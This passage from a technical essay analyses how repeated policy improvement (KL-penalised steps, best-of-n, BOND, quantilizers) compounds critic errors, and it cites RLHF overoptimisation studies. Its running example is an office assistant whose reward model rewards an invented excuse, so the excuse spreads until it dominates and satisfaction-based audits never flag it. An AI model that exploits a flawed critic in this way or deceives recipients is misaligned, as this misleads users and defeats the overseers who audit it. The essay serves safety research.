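Each score is the human's value for the action, multiplied by the ratio of the human's probability of taking it to π's. When the policy maximises the average logarithm of these scores, the ratio becomes a KL penalty for leaving π0. The result is a KL-penalised step with β = 1 and log Q^π0 as the score, so each action's new probability is proportional to its human probability times its human value. The algorithm therefore behaves as if its critic were frozen, even though it re-estimates the critic for every new policy.

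The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, positive rewards, exact estimates and a particular loss function that most practical methods don't use. In small grid worlds that met these conditions, the two methods produced nearly identical policies. Eysenbach and colleagues then tested standard CQL, which violates these conditions. In one grid, CQL with a large weight on pessimism made the same mistake as the one-step method, moving away from the high-reward cell in places where the best policy moves toward it. CQL and the one-step method also made similar choices on most of 100 random variants. Earlier studies had found that they perform similarly on many tasks but not all.

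The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how far a loop has gone beyond the human's values. Using those values also had a practical benefit in the experiments. A critic that estimates the human's values should underestimate any policy that is better than the human, and on four D4RL datasets the one-step critics underestimated the actual returns. CQL, which is designed to underestimate returns, overestimated them on two of the four.

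### Do larger datasets favour many rounds?

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dataset helps, as it should if many rounds fail because the records are thin. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps each, about a thousand times the usual amount, and checked that the records covered the tasks well. None of four standard methods, including plain imitation, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving a set of cubes one after another. A network up to 35 times larger was not enough either.

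They blame the length of the tasks. Many critics learn the value of a state from their own estimate of the next state's value, so errors accumulate along the chain. In a simple test, an agent had to make between 256 and 4,096 correct choices in a row. As the sequence grew longer, a critic that learned from the next state alone deteriorated faster than one that learned from the state 64 moves later. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens the chain and generally did best. It combines imitation with SARSA, which estimates the value of the recorded behaviour when applied to fixed records. Good coverage alone therefore doesn't make repeated re-estimation reliable on long tasks, and evaluating the demonstrator remains competitive even with very large datasets. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can discard the information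 needed to identify the best policy.

Choi and colleagues tried a compromise on nine D4RL tasks. They trained a chain of up to four policies, each penalised for its distance from the one before. The critic evaluated only the first policy, and they used its scores to train the later ones as well. They compared this with a single step with the same total allowance for change. With a small allowance, the two did about equally well, at 69.1 for four policies and 66.6 for one. With a moderately large allowance, four policies averaged 79.9 and one 41.9.

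Most of that gain was already present in the first policy of the chain, which scored about 71. That policy takes only a quarter of the total step, so the critic has to evaluate behaviour close to the records. The remaining steps added about 9 points, but nothing once the total allowance became very large. The results suggest that a system can usefully go somewhat further than the policy its critic evaluates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that the critic became more accurate.

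### How far can the critic's optimum be from the true one?

Each round selects the actions with the highest estimated scores. An action can score highest because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so selection favours overestimates. Evaluation then raises the scores of earlier actions that lead to the overrated one. The policy the critic scores highest can therefore be far from the best policy, even if every individual error is small.

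Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard bound. If the estimated value of every state is within ε of the truth in every round, then in the long run the policy's value falls short of the optimum in any state by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

The multiplier is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so the guarantee gives no information once ε exceeds about 0.005.

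The bound is pessimistic for most tasks, but no smaller multiplier would hold for all of them. An example with a row of numbered states proves this. An agent in state 1 stays there without penalty. In any other state, it can step toward state 1 without penalty or stay where it is and take a penalty, so it should always step. With γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01, the penalty for staying is 0.018 per move in state 2 and almost 0.18 far along the row. If the critic rates one state 0.01 too high and the state before it 0.01 too low, staying can look as good as stepping. An agent that then stays takes the penalty on every move, and far along the row its total loss approaches 1.8, which is 180 times the error. The next round corrects this state, but similar errors can then cause the same mistake one state further on, so the loop may never settle.

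Scherrer and Lesner show that a system can reduce the multiplier to 2γ/(1 − γ), or 18 for γ = 0.9, by cycling through the policies from many rounds instead of using only the latest. As a related precaution, Ross and Bagnell recommend training each new policy on scores collected for earlier policies as well as the current one.

### What does new experience add?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that fresh data prevents a policy from repeatedly exploiting the same errors. If a policy seeks out a state because the critic overrates it, new records will show what happens there. In the version of stop-or-climb where finishing really loses 10, the first attempts by the second round's policy would reveal the mistake, and the third round could return to stopping. The correction comes only after the policy has acted on the error, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

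*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, a 2026 study of robots that pack objects into a shelf, measured how much a newer critic contributes by itself. The researchers ran two rounds of tree search in a physics simulator. After each round, they trained the policy on every feasible action the search had tried, and trained the critic to predict how often the search succeeded after a given action. The finished system samples candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the highest critic score, without searching.

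The researchers could therefore combine the policy from one round with the critic from another. The first round's policy succeeded on 40.0% of new tasks with the first round's critic and on 66.7% with the second round's. With both components from the second round, success reached 80.0%. There were only 15 test tasks, so the newer critic accounts for four additional successes and the newer policy for two more. Even so, the experiment shows that stopping updates to the policy doesn't necessarily stop the loop, because a new critic also changes the system's behaviour if it chooses among the policy's proposals at run time.

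The simulator in this study can check exactly whether every object is in the shelf, so new experience reliably corrects the critic. The office assistant has no such check, and colleagues who receive an invented excuse may well be pleased. New experience would then confirm the critic's high score for lying.

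## How quickly do small improvements add up?

If the critic stays fixed and each distillation copies the improved policy perfectly, we can calculate the policy after any number of rounds. The calculations below use a moving reference, so each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

### KL-penalised steps

A KL-penalised step multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The second step does the same to the first step's output. With ∝ for "proportional to", which lets us leave out the rescaling,

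π2 ∝ π1 · exp(Q/β) ∝ π0 · exp(Q/β) · exp(Q/β) = π0 · exp(2Q/β)

and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π0 · exp(KQ/β)

With a fixed critic, K steps at penalty strength β give exactly the same policy as a single step from the human policy π0 at strength β/K. For example, ten small steps at β = 10 equal one large step at β = 1. K/β is the total tilt, the multiple of the critic's score that has accumulated in the exponent relative to π0. If β changes between rounds, the total tilt is the sum of the 1/β terms, so shrinking the steps keeps the total bounded only if they shrink fast enough. If the developer re-estimates the critic, the exponent contains the sum of all the critics' scores so far, each divided by β.

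*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this law for language models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. In each round, the model samples answers, a checker scores them, and the model learns to imitate the answers, each weighted in proportion to exp(score/β). The updated model then generates the samples for the next round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence. In its experiments, however, weakening the penalty did not match the results of moving the reference.

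### A rare exploit over ten rounds

Suppose one action exploits a flaw in the critic. The human takes it 1% of the time, the critic scores it 1 unit above every other action, and β = 1. The odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by e, about 2.72.

| Rounds | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence from the previous policy (nats) | KL divergence from the human policy (nats) |
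|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.05 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

No round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats. The ten per-round divergences sum to 0.49 nats, but the final policy is 4.56 nats from the human. KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last, so a developer who relied on this sum would underestimate the distance by a factor of about nine.

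The critic's score isn't a useful warning either, because a developer would see it improve fastest just as the exploit was becoming the policy's main behavior. Shu and colleagues show that as the total tilt grows, the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy. That variance is small while the exploit is rare and largest when the policy uses it about half the time. In this example, the average score rises by 0.017 in the first round, 0.24 in the fifth and 0.008 in the tenth.

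Making the exploit rarer delays this surprisingly little. The number of rounds it takes to reach even odds is β times the natural logarithm of the initial odds against it, divided by its advantage in score. When β equals that advantage, this takes 4.6 rounds for an exploit the human uses 1% of the time, 13.8 for one used one time in a million, and 20.7 for one in a billion. Each thousandfold reduction adds only about seven rounds, while doubling β doubles the number of rounds.

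The office assistant follows a similar course at β = 1 and looks promising at first. After three rounds, the polite refusal that offers other times has risen from 9.9% of replies to 71%, but the invented excuse has also risen, from 0.1% to 14%. The invented excuse reaches 59% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

### Best-of-n, top fractions and mixtures

Repeated best-of-n works like a knockout tournament. In the second round of best-of-2, each candidate is the better of two draws from the human policy, so the winner is the best of four. As Sessa and colleagues note, K rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^K. This is because the best of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do. The fraction F(y) of outputs that score no higher than y therefore becomes F(y)^n after one round, (F(y)^n)^n after two and F(y)^(n^K) after K.

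Twenty rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. The KL divergence from the human policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the equivalent number of samples, so it rises from 0.19 nats after the first round to about 12.9 after the twentieth. Each later round adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain duplicates, but it can be far too high when the top-scoring output is common. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. For the 1% exploit, the ceiling is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy at that ceiling always exploits the critic, so behaviour can change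 completely even when the KL divergence is modest.

Best-of-n compounds much faster than KL-penalised steps with a fixed score because each round ranks outputs against the latest policy. As the policy improves, the same output ranks lower, so one that beat 99% of the human policy's outputs may be only average a few rounds later. If the developer kept measuring rank against the human policy, twenty steps at β = 1 (the strength that matches best-of-2) would give only the equivalent of best-of-21, about 2.1 nats from the human policy.

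After K rounds, a quantilizer that takes the top fraction q of its own previous output has the top q^K of the original distribution. If the scores have no ties, each round adds log(1/q) to the KL divergence from the human policy. With q = 10%, each round adds 2.3 nats, and three rounds leave the top thousandth.

Another way to take a small step is to follow the new policy with probability a and the old one otherwise. After K rounds, the system still follows the human policy with probability (1 − a)^K. If a = 10%, that probability is 12% after 20 rounds and less than 1% after 44. The human's influence can fade much sooner in a task with many decisions. If the system chooses between the two policies separately at each decision, the chance that the human policy makes all 20 decisions in a 20-decision task is 12% after just one round.

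The next table shows all four kinds of step applied to the 1% exploit. In the last row, the new policy is the greedy one, which always uses the exploit.

| Step | Equivalent after K rounds | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised, β = 1 | One step at β = 1/K | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| Best-of-2 | Best-of-2^K | 2.0% | 27.5% | over 99.9% |
| Top half | Top 1/2^K | 2.0% | 32.0% | 100% |
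| 10% greedy policy mixed in | Human share of 0.9^K | 10.9% | 41.5% | 65.5% |

Mixing is the slowest of the steps, although it looks the most dangerous after one round. Each round, it replaces a tenth of what remains of the human policy, while the other steps multiply the exploit's odds or probability. Unlike the other steps, mixing can also introduce actions the human never takes.

Only the KL-penalised step depends on how much higher the critic scores one output than another. The other steps use only the ranking, so an exploit that the critic scores slightly above the alternatives spreads as fast as one it scores far above them. For example, if an exploit appears in one human output in a million and the critic ranks it first, its share reaches 65% after 20 rounds of best-of-2.

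### Small steps can reach further than one large step

The equivalence between K small steps and one large step assumes unlimited samples. With limited samples, the small steps can improve the policy more. A developer who takes one large step has to find high-scoring outputs among samples from the human policy, and training can't reinforce an output that is never sampled. After a few small steps, the model produces high-scoring outputs more often, so later steps have more of them to learn from.

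Shu and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider a set of useful answers that all score higher than the rest and that the original policy has some chance of producing. For the same total number of samples, drawing from the latest policy in each round is more likely to produce at least one useful answer than drawing every sample from the original policy. In the example of the 1% exploit, five samples from the human policy have a 4.9% chance of including the exploit, compared with 52% for one sample from each of the first five policies, starting with the human's.

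Imperfect distillation weakens this advantage, but in each round it lowers the chance of finding a useful answer by at most the distance between the actual policy and the ideal one. Shu and colleagues want correct answers to problems the model can rarely solve, which is a good reason to repeat the step. But the theorem defines a useful answer only by its score, so it applies equally to an exploit that the critic overrates.

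### Compounding in practice: BOND

Sessa and colleagues based their method, BOND (best-of-N distillation), on the tournament law. BOND trains the model toward the best-of-n distribution of a moving reference, which they call the anchor. Each time training completes a set number of steps, they replace the anchor with a copy of the current model.

Training teaches the model to copy the best-of-n distribution by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the two, one in each direction. One divergence penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-n would give, and the other penalises it for giving answers that best-of-n would rarely select. In an experiment on summarising news articles, minimising both brought the model closer to best-of-8 overall than minimising either alone.

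In the same setting, they compared the iterative version at n = 2 and n = 4, with a new anchor every 1,000 steps, against single-round versions at N = 4, 8 and 16. Only the iterative versions kept improving, and n = 4 improved faster than n = 2. Both approaches achieved about the same score at any given KL divergence from the original model. The advantage of iterating in this experiment was that the developer could keep going without choosing a large N at the start.

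That advantage is also a difficulty for safety, because a fixed N sets a limit in advance, whereas the effective N in iterative BOND depends on how long training runs. With n = 2 and perfect copying, training reaches best-of-1,024 after ten changes of anchor and best-of-1,048,576 after twenty.

J-BOND, the practical version, uses a running average of the model as its anchor. At every training step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction η of the way toward the model's. With η = 0.02, this is about as fast as copying the model every 50 steps. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two schemes raised the reward equally, but the running average kept the model considerably closer to where it started. A larger η made the reward rise faster. An extra KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the model's drift from the original policy and could improve the balance between reward and distance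 from that policy. But because the anchor itself moves, the penalty slows the drift without limiting how far it can go.

Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with standard reinforcement learning under a KL penalty toward the original model, using four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The standard method's reward and KL divergence from the original model depended heavily on the penalty strength. J-BOND did not require choosing a penalty strength, and it reached higher reward at the same divergence. Its divergence grew nearly linearly, as does the divergence given by the formula for repeated best-of-2 after the first few rounds.

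Google DeepMind used J-BOND for RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 as well as Gemma 1.1. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3's reinforcement learning stage built on improved versions of BOND and two related methods, WARM and WARP. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

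In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked out where repeated best-of-n ends if each round replaces the policy with its best-of-n version. If the original policy gives every answer some probability, the loop converges to a policy that gives only the critic's top-scoring answers, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time when the critic judges each comparison. They consider iterative BOND too computationally demanding because each round needs many new samples, and they propose a more efficient algorithm with nearly the same end point.

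Sessa and colleagues compare BOND to iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In iterated amplification, a person who can consult copies of the current model answers harder questions than either could alone. A new model learns to imitate the combination, and the person then works with copies of the new model. BOND also alternates between a slow, improved procedure and a fast imitation of it, with the slow procedure being to generate several answers and compare their rewards. Iterated amplification keeps a person in charge of how to use the model at every stage, while in BOND a reward model picks the answer. Any safety that comes from the person's judgement therefore doesn't carry over to BOND.

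### Does a bound on risk survive repetition?

If the chance of catastrophe under the trusted distribution is at most c, then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of that distribution has at most a c/q chance of catastrophe. The worst case occurs when the critic ranks every catastrophic option in that top fraction.

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers what happens to this guarantee when quantilization is repeated. Demski proposes applying quantilization to whole question-answering systems. People supply the first distribution of candidate systems and the first rule for scoring them. The systems selected in each round then generate the distribution and scoring rule for the next, with a distillation after each round to limit the computation needed.

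In the same essay, Demski raises the main objection to this proposal, which is that quantilizers limit risk but iteration removes the limit. If each round selects from the previous round's output, the bound after K rounds is c/q^K. If c is one in a million and q is 10%, the bound is one in 100,000 after one round, one in 1,000 after three and 1 after six. A bound of 1 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. At that point the original argument no longer gives any reason to think catastrophe unlikely, though this doesn't make it likely.

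Demski also sketches a possible reply, which is that each round will very probably improve the scoring rule and the proposed distribution. Later rounds could then recognise catastrophic options and select against them, whereas the first round could only avoid optimizing too hard. If the risk per round falls fast enough, the total risk can stay negligible over any number of rounds. For example, if the first round carries a risk of one in 100,000 and the risk halves each round after that, the total never exceeds one in 50,000.

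Selecting the top 10% of options can multiply the share of catastrophic ones by ten, so better judgement would have to remove at least 90% of those in every round to guarantee that the risk doesn't rise, and 95% to halve it. Demski doesn't know how to argue that the improvement would be enough. The essay suggests requiring each new system to have, say, half its predecessor's chance of catastrophe, and stopping if the process can't find one. But the earlier systems would have to estimate that chance, and a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

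Errors can also accumulate through the scoring rules. A poor rule may select a poor system, which then proposes the next rule, and the scheme may not correct the mistake. Demski adds that even the first round may need a very small q to find a system that fits the human feedback well. Systems with coherent but wrong values might be more common than that in the starting distribution, which would make c greater than q and the guarantee vacuous even in the first round.

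The reply also depends on the critic improving. A frozen critic is no better at recognising a catastrophic option in the last round than in the first, but the small improvements still compound.

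## Do fewer rounds or smaller steps keep the total bounded?

Allowing only a few rounds is the simplest way to stop small improvements from compounding, but it works only if the size of each step is limited too. With KL-penalised steps and a fixed critic, the total tilt after K rounds is K/β. The human uses the exploit 1% of the time. After ten rounds, the policy uses it 1.1% of the time if β = 100, 2.7% if β = 10 and 99.6% if β = 1.

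Fixing β as well works only if the critic's scale stays the same. If a developer retrains the reward model and the new scores span twice the range, each round at the old β tilts the policy twice as far. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it avoids this problem, but how much a cap on rounds limits the total depends on n. Ten rounds of best-of-16 equal a single choice among about a trillion samples, compared with 1,024 for best-of-2. With greedy steps, a cap prevents almost nothing, because the policy reached the critic's optimum in two rounds on the stop-or-climb task and four on the car-rental task.

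### What counts as a round?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a loop in which developers collect new preference labels, retrain the reward model and then train the policy against it. They ran four rounds, each with 6,000 training steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. The experiment therefore had four improvement steps if each round counts as one, or 24,000 small ones if each training step does. The first round alone could take the policy more than 200 nats from its starting point, and by then its true score had collapsed.

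Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without an explicit penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so a round that is twice as long produces about four times the divergence.

The starting policy for each round also matters. Wolf and colleagues compared runs that continued from the latest policy with runs that restarted from the original imitation policy each round and kept only the new labels. The restarted runs improved with each round, but the continued runs overoptimized again in the second, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting resets the policy's drift to zero each round, while the critic keeps improving.

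A developer may not know that a new system is starting from an old one. Suppose every developer stops after three rounds at β = 1, which raises the exploit's share of replies from 1% to 17%. If the first system then writes half of the "human" replies in the next developer's training data, the exploit makes up 9% of that data, and three more rounds raise it to 66%. A third system, trained on an equal mix of human replies and the second system's, reaches 91% after three rounds of its own, even though each developer kept to the cap. These figures are inferred from the compounding law, not measured in real systems, but they show that a cap has to count the rounds already present in the data.

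### Stopping at a distance

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before further optimization does harm. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true gain R followed

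R = d · (A − B · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (A − B · log d) for reinforcement learning

where A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The formulas put the best stopping distance at d = A/(2B) for best-of-n and d = exp(A/B − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond that distance the gain shrinks, reaching zero at twice the best distance (four times the KL divergence) for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the best distance (7.4 times the divergence) for reinforcement learning.

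A developer would have to measure the constants again for each setup. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a limit found on a small model may hold for a larger one. But reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so the two methods need different limits. They looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the critic's score rather than against divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

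*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within D nats of the original can then gain at most

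σ · √( 2 · min{ D, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first term in the minimum is there because a policy that stays within D nats cannot raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2D). The second is there because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and even the best of the relevant ones is unlikely to be much better than that term allows. Moving further than the data supports brings no more gain and risks overoptimization, so the recommended distance limit is about log(pM). For 300,000 comparisons, this is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if p = 1%. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 2.3 nats.

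In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the best true reward grew in line with the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest of their three critics, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%, so the first two fit almost equally well. The recommended limit is still hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset. It also seems too strict for reinforcement learning, since Wolf and colleagues' policies kept improving up to about 50 nats with at most a few thousand comparisons, for which log M is below 9.

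New labels between rounds should let the policy go further. If the developer splits a distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R = d · (A − B · log d + B · log k)

and the best stopping distance is k times as far away. The calculation assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that distances, measured as the square root of KL divergence, simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and that a little overoptimization remained after four.

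### Stopping when harm appears

The developer cares about whether the system has started to do harm, and a limit on distance is only a proxy for that. The developer could measure harm directly by auditing a sample of outputs after each round. Suppose the human uses an exploit once in a million times, the critic scores it 1 unit above the rest, and auditors read 100 outputs per round. At β = 1, the auditors would probably find nothing after round 8, when the exploit makes up 0.3% of outputs. They would almost certainly find it after round 11, when its share is 5.6%, and by round 14 its share is more than half. At β = 10, the exploit reaches the same shares after 80, 110 and 140 rounds.

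Smaller steps therefore give people more rounds to notice a problem, but they don't change where the loop is heading. In the version of stop-or-climb where finishing loses 10, greedy steps give people no chance to notice it beforehand, because the whole loss occurs in the second round.

An audit also depends on people recognising the harm. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments measure only the gap between the reward model and the labels. The labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when labellers prefer an answer that merely looks right. The office assistant's invented excuse is such an answer, so auditors who rate replies by how pleased the recipient is will never tell the developer to stop.

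### Steps that shrink

A developer who doesn't want to fix the number of rounds in advance can make each step smaller than the last. This bounds the total tilt only if the sum of the 1/β terms converges. The table shows four schedules applied to the 1% exploit.

| Successive values of 1/β | Total tilt after 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Limit | Exploit's share after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
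| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 2.9 | 7.5 | None | 94.7% |

The first and last schedules start out similarly, with totals of 1.75 and 1.83 after three rounds. But under the last schedule, the odds of the exploit keep growing roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The exploit becomes the majority behaviour in round 56, and its share approaches 100% if the loop continues. The third schedule does converge, but its total is too large for convergence to provide any protection.

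A finite total limits how far the policy can move from the human's. If the total tilt is T and the critic's scores span at most B units, no action can become more than exp(TB) times as likely as it was under the human policy. For T = 2 and B = 1 that factor is 7.4, so something the human does once in a million times stays below one in 100,000. The guarantee weakens quickly as the scores spread out. The office assistant's scores span 3 units, which raises the factor to 403 at T = 2, and the invented excuse goes from 0.1% to 4.4% of replies. In a long task with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, action values can span up to 100 units. At T = 2 the factor is then exp(200), which is too large to rule anything out.

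Other kinds of step need their own schedules. The smallest step in repeated best-of-n is n = 2, so a developer can bound the total only by stopping or changing the method. If each round mixes in a share of the greedy policy that starts at 10% and halves each round, the system still follows the human policy 81% of the time in the limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the human policy's share after K rounds is 1/(K + 1), which falls to 1% after 99 rounds.

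A shrinking schedule also removes most of the reason to repeat the step. With a fixed critic and perfect copying, the halving schedule ends at the same policy as one step at β = 0.5. Spreading that step over many rounds can still help the developer find rare good answers or collect new labels. But after five rounds only 3% of the total tilt remains, so a developer who wants more improvement has to restart the schedule. Running it four times gives a total tilt of 8 and takes the exploit to 97%.

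### Guarantees that cover one step

Several well-known reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately take small steps and come with proofs that the next policy is at least as good as the current one. These proofs do not bound how far a sequence of such steps can go.

The oldest is conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Each round mixes in the greedy policy with probability α. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give its guarantee in a slightly simplified form:

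J(new) ≥ L(new) − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward. L estimates J as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one, and ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage, in any state, of the greedy choice over the old policy. The estimated gain grows in proportion to α, but the deduction grows with α², so if the greedy policy offers any gain on average, a small enough α guarantees some improvement.

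The safe step can be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a greedy policy that is better by ε in every state, the guaranteed gain is largest at α = 0.25%. Even at that rate, the human policy's share of decisions would halve about every 274 rounds. As the policy approaches the critic's optimum, the available gain shrinks, which lowers the best α regardless of how far the policy has moved from the human's.

Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee from mixtures to any change of policy. Their lower bound subtracts a multiple of the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Maximising this bound in every round, with exact values, produces a sequence of policies that never gets worse. The multiplier is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², or 39,600ε for γ = 0.99, which would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead takes the best step it can find within a trust region,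 which is set by a fixed average KL divergence from the current policy and so moves with it. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses a similar bound for language-model agents, which also covers a single update.

*Mirror Learning* (2022) treats ordinary policy iteration and trust-region methods as one family, whose members differ in how much they penalise a change of policy. Ordinary policy iteration has no penalty. Trust-region learning penalises KL divergence from the latest policy, but it still improves in every round and converges to the set of optimal policies. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) places PPO in the same family. Under the idealised conditions of these proofs, the penalty affects the intermediate policies and the speed of learning, but the sequence still converges to optimal policies.

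*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) addresses unstable learning, which may not be the danger a safety researcher expects from the title. When the critic is only an estimate, greedy policy iteration often improves quickly and then oscillates between better and worse policies. The paper's algorithms choose each new policy to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over the current one, and continue until they can find no improvement. The paper also proves a tighter bound than Kakade and Langford's, which allows the policy to move further in each round and improve faster.

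One of their theorems includes a term that could limit total distance. It subtracts a penalty for the new policy's distance from a baseline policy, ideally the one that collected the data. The baseline is typically the current policy, but the theorem permits any choice. If the baseline were always the human demonstrator, the guarantee would weaken as the policy moved away from human behaviour.

These results also don't transfer fully to large neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that no version of conservative or safe policy iteration keeps its guarantee for each step when a function approximator, such as a neural network, replaces the table of values. Agrawal and colleagues describe TRPO, PPO and GRPO as enforcing steady improvement only approximately.

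### Why small KL limits add up to a large distance

KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so the total divergence after many rounds can be much larger than the sum of each round's divergence. Suppose that the human's answers vary in length according to a normal distribution, and the critic's score rises in proportion to length. Each KL-penalised step then shifts the whole distribution toward longer answers by the same amount. A shift of m standard deviations produces a divergence of m²/2 nats, so a step of 0.14 standard deviations produces about 0.01 nats. Ten such steps shift the distribution by 1.4 standard deviations, which is about 1 nat from the human policy, and a hundred steps bring the total to about 100 nats.

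If the ten steps pointed in unrelated directions, their squared lengths would add up and the total would be only 0.1 nats. Repeated improvement with the same critic is the unfavourable case, because every step pushes toward the same high-scoring actions. To stay within 1 nat over K such rounds, a developer would have to limit each round to 1/K² nats, which is 0.0001 nats each for a hundred rounds.

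For the same reason, the total can grow without bound even if the limit shrinks every round. Suppose the limit for round k is 0.01/k² nats. The limits sum to less than 0.017 nats, but the matching distances shrink only as 1/k, so their sum is infinite. The policy in the example would be 1 nat from the human after about 12,000 rounds and would keep moving away. For the total to stay bounded, the square roots of the limits must have a finite sum.

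### Does splitting a fixed budget help?

For a given total tilt, taking one step or several gives the same result if the steps are KL-penalised, the critic is fixed and the policy is unrestricted. Choi and colleagues studied cases where the results differ. They split a total budget T, which plays the role of the total tilt, into K steps of size T/K, and each step uses the previous policy as its reference.

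They first show that several steps can reach policies that no single step can. Their example has two coordinates, starts at (1, 1), and minimises ½(x₁² + 2x₂²) with a charge for squared distance from the reference. One step of size h leads to

( 1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h) )

and two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step would need h = 3 to bring the first coordinate to 1/4, but that leaves the second at 1/7. No other value of h does better, so the two-step result is out of reach.

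Under this kind of penalty, dividing the same budget into smaller steps takes the system closer to the critic's optimum. In the example, a single step of size 2 has the same nominal total as two steps of size 1, but it stops at (1/3, 1/5), further from the optimum at (0, 0). Four steps of size 0.5 get to about (0.20, 0.06). Choi and colleagues state that T does not measure how far the actions move.

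Their main experiment used the nine D4RL tasks, which cover three simulated robots, with four training runs for each setting. The one-step method was TD3+BC, which maximises the critic's score while penalising squared distance from the recorded actions. The first policy in each longer chain is trained with the same kind of penalty. The table gives average scores for three ranges of T, and the share of settings in the upper two ranges with an average below 20.

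| Steps | T up to 1.5 | T from 1.5 to 10 | T from 10 to 40 | Low scores, T above 1.5 |
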